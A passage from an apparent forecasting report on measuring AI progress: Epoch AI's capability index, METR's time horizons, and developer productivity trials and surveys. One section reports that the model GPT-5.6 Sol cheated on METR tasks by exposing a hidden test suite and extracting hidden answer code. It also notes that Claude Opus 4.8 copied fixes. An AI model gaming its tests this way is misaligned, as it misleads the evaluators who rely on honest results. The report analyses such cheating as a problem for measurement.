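Since no one has data from a future acceleration, the researchers generated artificial scores in which capability suddenly began to grow twice as fast. They then fitted a line with one bend and compared the slopes on either side. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the method detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

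The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one in every ten periods that analysts check contained a real acceleration, and the method caught all of them, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

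### The index from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI rescales the results for the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists some of the models that set records, based on the data Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
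| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

In this analysis, the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the trend continues, the line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. The width of that interval equals about eight months of growth. The blogger Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Epoch AI has since placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable on the index, but he gives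 no score.

Epoch AI had already found faster growth from 2024 with a different method. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rates at about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 afterwards, and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The September 2026 analysis leaves out those early models and still finds a large difference, so the acceleration doesn't depend on them.

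Part of the change was a one-off jump. In mid-September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of growth at the older rate. A single bent line can only show this jump as faster growth. But a one-off jump can't explain why the record kept rising at the new rate for almost two years.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Epoch AI says the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, but the estimated break in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Either the estimated date is off by a few months, or something else began the acceleration.

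The public index doesn't clearly show another acceleration since then. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record rose at a rate of 18 points a year, which looks like an acceleration. But no later model in the data beat Fable 5, and extending the period to 1 September lowers the rate to between 13 and 14 points a year, which removes the apparent acceleration. METR did find an acceleration since October 2025 on Anthropic's index, the AECI, but that index covers different models and tests.

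### What "twice as fast" means

The ECI has no natural unit. Epoch AI says that absolute scores and slopes mean nothing by themselves, but that a change in slope shows whether progress has sped up or slowed down. Comparing slopes solves part of the problem, because the ratio between the old and new rates doesn't depend on the unit. The ratio would be the same if Epoch AI had set GPT-5 at 1,500 instead of 150.

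Stretching one part of the scale more than another can change the ratio between two gains. Suppose the record ECI score rises from 120 to 128 in one period and to 143 in the next period of equal length. The second gain is 1.9 times the first in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A horizon that started at one minute would therefore reach about 3 minutes and then 24, so the second gain would be about ten times the first in minutes. A scale that compressed the higher scores could remove the acceleration entirely without changing the models' ranking.

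The spacing on the ECI depends on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve. The resulting scale has some support, since capability grows roughly linearly with time and with the logarithm of training computation, although the method uses neither time nor computation as an input. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a capability of 3 means. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion.

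Epoch AI also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024, six months after the acceleration in the ECI and less than half as large. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so the 40% figure also depends on a choice of scale. The two results make it more likely that something changed in 2024, but "90% faster" describes the ECI, not AI progress in general.

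The same problem affects forecasts, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Measuring the time between two models reaching the same score avoids this, since stretching the scale doesn't change the dates. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, about four months after GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model in the series to pass that level. The true lag in capability could be longer, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

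### Saturated tests

The formula puts no upper limit on the ECI, but the benchmarks it combines have maximum scores. If a model scored 100% on all of them, only the penalty on large values would keep its estimated capability finite.

The uncertainty has already grown for recent models. The 90% interval is less than 3 points wide for o1 and more than 6 for Claude Fable 5. Saturation may explain part of this, but intervals also tend to widen with distance from the two models whose scores Epoch AI fixes, and GPT-4's interval is even wider than Claude Fable 5's.

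Epoch AI deals with saturated benchmarks by continuing to add unsaturated ones. New tests add uncertainty, because most models score near zero on them at first. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. A model that later does well on one would then get a capability score that is too high until further results corrected the estimate.

Faulty questions cause a different error. The method interprets a score at the lowered ceiling as partial mastery and underestimates the best models.

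### The choice of tests

The choice of benchmarks in an index could change how it ranks models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In an analysis they cite, Burnham found that two factors explain most of the variation in scores. The first resembles general capability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

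Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives its questions twice the weight in the index, because the method uses each benchmark's average score. Estimating capability from individual questions would avoid this, but for many benchmarks researchers can get only the averages.

Epoch AI's index puts Claude Fable 5 slightly above Claude Opus 5, at 162.5 and 161.6. *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities* reports that Opus 5 scores 160.7 on Anthropic's index, while Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, scores 159.5. A gap of about one point is well within the error on Epoch AI's index, so these results don't establish which model is better.

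Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit the resulting bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Ho and colleagues suggest that users who distrust the mix of benchmarks choose their own or change the weights. That makes the index more relevant to a particular question, but it also lets a forecaster pick tests that support a preferred conclusion.

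No choice of weights removes the bias towards tidy, easily graded tasks that most benchmarks share.

### Missing models

A public index can include a model only after outsiders have tested it or its developer has published enough scores. Epoch AI's September data do not include Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Epoch AI says that when a model has no score, it is most likely trying to collect more results, but this does little to help it score models that companies keep private. If progress accelerated inside a company, the index would therefore be late to show it.

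Releasing a model doesn't always solve the problem. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's protective policies, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Testers couldn't readily tell whether a Mythos-class model or a weaker one was answering under the same name, and the rate of fallback to the weaker model was 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark. If the index included such results, its highest score as of September 2026 may be too low.

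Anthropic can score its unreleased models with its own version of the method. A third-party reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes a dataset of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the public benchmarks with the internal ones, so a score on Anthropic's index can't be placed directly on Epoch AI's trend line.

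## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it completes

METR's time horizon measures models in human working time, so it doesn't have the fixed maximum of an ordinary benchmark. Once models can do every eight-hour task, testers can in principle write tasks that take people a week or a year and put the results on the same scale. The unit is also easier to interpret than a point on the ECI, since most people have some idea of what a programmer gets done in three hours.

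### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The calculation has three steps:

1. Time skilled people on a set of tasks. They know the field but have no background in the particular task.
2. Give the same tasks to a model and record which attempts succeed.
3. Fit a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and find the task length at which the curve passes 50% or 80%.

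The tasks draw on skills used in software engineering and research. The easiest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language, take people a few seconds. Lee describes an eight-hour task that involves speeding up software for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor. One of the longest, repairing the control program of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip, takes about 30 hours.

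For a task that takes people a time *t*, the curve is

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For an 80% chance, a task has to be ln(4) ÷ *β* doublings shorter than *h*. If *β* is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter, at about 2.4 hours, and the 99% horizon is under four minutes. So a user can't hand a model with a 12-hour horizon a day and a half of work and rely on the result. The 12 hours are also how long the task takes a human, not how long the model works.

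The scale has a practical maximum because METR needs tasks that the model fails. If a model solves nearly everything in a suite whose longest tasks take about 30 hours, METR can't tell a horizon of 40 hours from one of 400. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

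*How to game the METR plot* argues that the plot's straight line is nearly a product of the method, because once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the trend. This is partly right. If task lengths are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, equal gains in success multiply the horizon by equal factors, so steady gains look exponential. But the logistic curve doesn't include release dates, so the line would have gone flat if models had stopped improving in 2024. The essay's point about selection is stronger. METR mostly tests models that it expects to extend the frontier, and developers are trying to improve on the same kind of task.

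### The series and its doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table's values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from that revision. Lee reported the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and the last figure comes from METR's results page.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
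|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

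GPT-2, released in 2019, could complete tasks about two seconds long. Estimates of how fast this time horizon has grown depend on the starting year and the task suite.

| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Growth per year, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

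The effect of the new suite is hard to see in the first row because METR reused the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the second row, the revision shortened the doubling time by a fifth, and none of that change came from new models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Both shifts made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

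METR also changed the software that runs the tests, though this mattered less. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software on the old tasks, but on the new suite, the three models that METR tested with both versions got nearly the same time horizons.

Forecasters have mostly chosen doubling times between the extremes. In *Q1 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland chose 4.5. The seven-month figure (196 days) averages in an earlier, slower period, so it suits a forecaster who expects the recent pace to slow.

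One reason to distrust the 89-day figure is that the method assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated how difficulty for AI varies with human time from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Fithian's method also predicted held-out results better than the standard one.

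Part of the growth since 2024 came from models crossing that easy stretch. On the revised suite, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, doubling about every 2.7 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, growth that was entirely beyond the easy stretch, it doubled about every 3.7 months. Two pairs of models with wide intervals are not conclusive, but the comparison suggests a doubling time closer to four months than three, which is still faster than the long-run trend.

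### Few long tasks, and fewer human times

The revised suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR reports that people completed timed attempts at only five of them, and the other 26 have estimated times. The old suite had six timed tasks of that length. Adding tasks still narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the top of which fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

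ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, worked out how much errors in the human times matter. METR normally uses the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact, which ignores failed attempts and the uncertainty in an average of very few. The reanalysis, by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, let these uncertainties flow through to the final numbers:

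- Including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%.
- Taking people's failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moves every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.
- The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version.

An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. It does change the date at which AI is forecast to complete tasks of a given length. An error of a factor of 2.3 moves that date by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a four-month doubling time.

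An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which outsiders can't check without more data from METR. If so, their times would be shorter than a typical professional's, the horizons of the best models would be too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. Errors in the 26 estimated times could make the slope either too steep or too shallow.

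In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws a much harsher conclusion from the human data. He argues that METR's group of test-takers is very small and biased towards its own circle, and that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His complaint about the sample is a good reason to distrust any single horizon, but it casts less doubt on the trend, as just explained. Ho and colleagues also found that time horizons are closely related to a capability score built from other benchmarks, which is hard to explain if the horizons carry no information.

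### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, cheating made a bigger difference to METR's result than any uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed part of the secret test suite. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

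Sol's 50% horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored these attempts. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is at least 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. Which figure is right would depend on most of the suite's long tasks, and there are only 31 of them.

Every rule for scoring cheating attempts relies on an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting them all as failures assumes that it couldn't have done the tasks, counting them as successes assumes that it could, and leaving them out assumes that it cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't do. Cursor's experience with Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that the correct score lies between those given by the first two rules, since the model copied most of its successful fixes but kept most of its score when it could no longer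 copy. A forecaster who needs an upper bound on a dangerous ability should still take the highest figure seriously. Sol's result is almost useless for estimating the trend unless METR applies the same rule to every model.

Even a single rule might not be enough, because a model's rate of cheating can vary. METR believes the rate can depend partly on the prompts in its test software. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

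### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results from a larger set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed public models on abilities that could help speed up AI R&D. Its full title also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models' abilities continued to grow exponentially on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement.

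In one of the judgement tasks, models designed a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers found none of the proposals useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judgement is reasonable to test because a researcher who can run experiments but can't tell good ideas from bad ones will waste most of those experiments, and the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone requires choosing which ideas to pursue.

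There was still progress on evaluation design. METR's raters judged models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". These ratings are evidence of improvement, but forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from them because nobody knows how far apart the two ratings are or how far "borderline" is from useful. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

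METR was already using such tests in its reviews of single models. In September, METR (2026) had ten working days to examine Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and used five tasks. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested conceptual reasoning on arguments that people had rated. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, which can't be determined from a time horizon alone.

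The longer tasks let the method measure more capable models, but it is as hard as before to find out how long the tasks take people. If METR estimates six weeks for a task that takes people three, a model's horizon in that range will be twice as long as it should be. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

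### Horizons for other kinds of work

A model's time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the method to existing benchmarks outside METR's own suite. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

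The UK government's AI Security Institute has independently used the method on cybersecurity tasks. In May 2026 its newest results were above the trend since 2024. The institute also estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, which is close to Kokotajlo's estimate for the 50% horizon.

These comparisons make it unlikely that the fast growth METR measured is an accident of its task suite. But most of the other tests also mainly use tasks with clear goals and checkable answers. As Witkin points out, METR itself listed ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a heavy penalty for a mistake.

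*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates how much time horizons vary between kinds of software engineering tasks. The author judges that in early 2026 horizons were about 20 times longer than METR's estimates, and possibly more than 100 times longer, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The author puts them at two or three times shorter than METR's on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. By those figures, the same model's horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on the first kind of task than on the second, a difference equal to almost two years of growth at a four-month doubling time.

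On some tasks, a model can write its own tests and keep improving its solution against them until the budget runs out. A bad decision does little harm if a failed test exposes it. These tasks were already the easiest to train on, so models have two advantages on them. When a model can't easily check its own work, poor judgement does more damage, even if the developer could grade the result.

The author tried this on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. With one or two hours of written guidance at the start and occasional reminders, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. On an AI research task that involved improving something experts had already optimised, it made only a few days' to just over a week's progress. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was bad at choosing which ideas to pursue. These are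 one person's estimates from a handful of undisclosed projects, so the gap between the software and research results is more reliable than the exact ratios.

The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. If horizons on ordinary company work stay two to three times shorter than METR's, and both double every four months, they reach any given length four to six months later. If the gap keeps widening, horizons on ordinary work double more slowly, and the error grows with every year of the forecast. Redwood's author saw no rapid widening as of March 2026, but Naam argues that the gap grew between June and October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) at least supports the claim that the gap is large, since agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October.

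### Whether the trend should bend upwards

AI Futures Project argues that a time horizon can become infinite, and Redwood Research explains how. Long tasks fail because mistakes accumulate, so a model that detects and corrects its mistakes can keep working.

A simple model shows how catching mistakes could make the time horizon grow faster than exponentially. Suppose an AI makes an average of one serious mistake per hour of human-equivalent work, and any mistake it fails to catch ruins the task. If it catches none, its 50% horizon is ln(2), or about 0.7 hours. Catching half its mistakes doubles the horizon, catching 75% doubles it again, and catching 87.5% doubles it a third time. Each doubling requires half as many percentage points of improvement as the last. If the share of mistakes the AI catches rises at a steady rate, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the horizon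 becomes infinite when the share reaches 100%.

The same model can also produce an ordinary exponential. If the share of mistakes that the AI *misses* halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months and never becomes infinite. The theory doesn't determine which of the two quantities improves steadily, so the argument for an eventual bend needs data on error recovery.

Progress on easily checked software tasks has outrun the expectations of Redwood's author, who thinks it is clearly superexponential. This was one reason he almost doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028, to slightly under 30%. But mistakes are easiest to find in these tasks, and he also thinks judgement improves more slowly than other abilities. Superexponential progress on these software tasks is therefore weak evidence of superexponential progress in research as a whole.

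Even if the trend bends, it is unclear what very long time horizons would mean, as METR (2026) points out in a note on the method's limits. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or it might be able to do the whole project without feedback. None of METR's tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person, so we can't tell from the data which reading is right. Most human projects that last months also require collaboration, which makes "a three-year task for one person" an odd thing to extrapolate towards.

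### From a horizon to a date

A forecaster who sets these doubts aside and assumes a constant doubling time still has to choose a starting point. The next table starts from a 50% horizon of 16 hours and assumes a working year of 2,000 hours, or 167 hours a month.

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
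| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |

Setting the target at year-long tasks instead of month-long ones doubles the predicted wait. Assuming that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months instead of every four nearly doubles it again. Together, the two choices move the predicted date from about one year away to about four.

The forecast also depends on the required success rate. Kokotajlo's anchor for an Automated Coder is a horizon at 80% success, and in early 2026 he lowered it from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the milestone about six months closer. A forecaster who compares his anchor with a 50% horizon will predict the milestone too early. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50%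 horizon, so it would reach one working year in about 37 months, compared with 28 for the 50% horizon.

The starting value also adds uncertainty. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months, it will reach one working year in 30 months starting from GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest score of 11 hours. Starting from 270 hours, it will take less than 12 months, and the horizon already exceeds the one-month target.

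## Measuring how much AI speeds up developers

Uplift measures how much faster people work when they use a model in their own jobs, whereas a time horizon measures what the model can do alone on a test task. Uplift therefore includes the time people lose to bad suggestions and to checking the model's work. Published figures for programmers range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain.

Some of that spread comes from the word itself. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates several meanings that a survey question can easily mix up:

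- Serial labour acceleration of 4x means that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings, but without AI.
- Parallel labour acceleration of 4x means that AI is as useful as having four times as many employees. This is worth much less, since extra people can't shorten steps that have to happen in order.
- Current work acceleration of 4x means that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

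The third figure can be high even when AI helps little, because people use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand. For example, if a researcher spends an hour using AI to make a chart that would take ten hours by hand, that counts as a tenfold speed-up even if the chart was barely worth the hour.

### Randomised trials

A trial can avoid this problem if developers choose their tasks before they know whether they may use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, run for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with an AI assistant, running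 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That is an uplift of 0.84x (1 ÷ 1.19). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well, so Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The slowdown is also weak evidence about current models. The developers'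 mistaken belief that AI had sped them up remains more useful, because most later uplift figures from AI companies come from asking staff.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Those central figures correspond to uplifts of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both intervals include a slowdown.

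METR considers both figures too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another never finished a task the coin flip had assigned to the group without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

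A study can miss most of AI's effect if developers keep even a few tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI does nothing for seven of them but cuts the other three to 12 minutes each. Her total falls from 20 hours to 14.6, an uplift of 1.37x. If she kept those three tasks out of the study, METR would measure no uplift.

How much this matters depends on which developers and tasks are missing. METR thinks that only a minority are missing, which limits the bias, but that these probably include the heaviest users of AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, made assumptions that deliberately favoured large speed-ups among the missing cases. This raised the overall speed-up from 6% to 20%, which is not meant as a best guess. Even under those assumptions, correcting for selection would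 leave developers far from twice as fast.

The trial had another problem, which correcting for selection can't fix. Developers increasingly ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called the method unreliable. METR could instead assign each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI, but then even more developers would refuse to join. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, but that would lose the realism that set the original trial apart.

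### Records of output

Company records include the AI enthusiasts who avoid trials. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that a developer submits for review and adds to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

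Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09x. That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This gave their preferred estimate of 1.46x. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, found an average gain of 14% to 18% after adoption, compared with 42% in the simplest model. The researchers think the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

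The target gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes. But human review did not keep up, as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown in mature projects. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

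Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with further use. If that later growth came from practice, it should fade once everyone is experienced, but if it came from better models, it could continue. The data don't show which caused it, because three stronger models came out while use was climbing. When He and colleagues tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

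Pull requests are also an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

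| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The economists had no direct measure of software quality, and their data leave out programs that companies write for internal use.

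A forecaster could reach very different conclusions depending on which row of this table they use. The Automated Coder milestone concerns only coding, so the upper rows seem closest to it, and 17.3x is already near the 20x that Kokotajlo associates with that milestone. But developers are clearly still needed, so lines of code are a poor measure of uplift. Releases are closer to what people value, though they also depend on work unrelated to coding.

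### Staff surveys

Neither trials nor public records cover the unreleased models that AI companies use internally, so forecasters have relied on surveys of staff. In Anthropic's surveys, the average estimated speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in about seven months, ending in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In a survey between those two, 16 employees estimated their gains from Claude Opus 4.6 at 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or 2.5x. The estimates clearly rose, but the exact rate of growth is uncertain because each survey reported a different kind of average.

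In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected to a related survey's framing, small sample and coarse answer options. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25x, which is about one and a half times the true figure of 0.84x. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their 4x estimate should be 2.7x.

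Follow-up questions could make such surveys more reliable. Anthropic asked 18 employees about the strengths and weaknesses of Mythos Preview, according to the system card, the report published with the model. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. When Anthropic discussed the question with respondents for the previous model, the numbers fell. It suspected they would fall again, but did not hold those discussions this time.

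Before the staff polls of October 2026, the 4x figure was almost the only direct public evidence of how much Anthropic's newest models sped up its work. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had not published the question or made clear what it meant by "productivity". Redwood's own low-confidence guess was a serial labour acceleration of 1.55x, and 1.75x for research engineering alone. If the speed-up really were 4x, Redwood would cut its median forecast of the time until an Automated Coder from four years to 1.3, mostly because models would already have to be much more capable than it had thought.

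### From faster coding to faster research

Researchers also read, plan, discuss and wait for experiments, and faster coding doesn't shorten any of that. If coding takes up a share *c* of the work and AI makes it *s* times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *c*) + *c* ÷ *s*)

When coding takes half of a developer's time, making it four times faster speeds up their work overall by 1.6x, and making it 20 times faster gives 1.9x. Even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace, because the other half takes as long as before.

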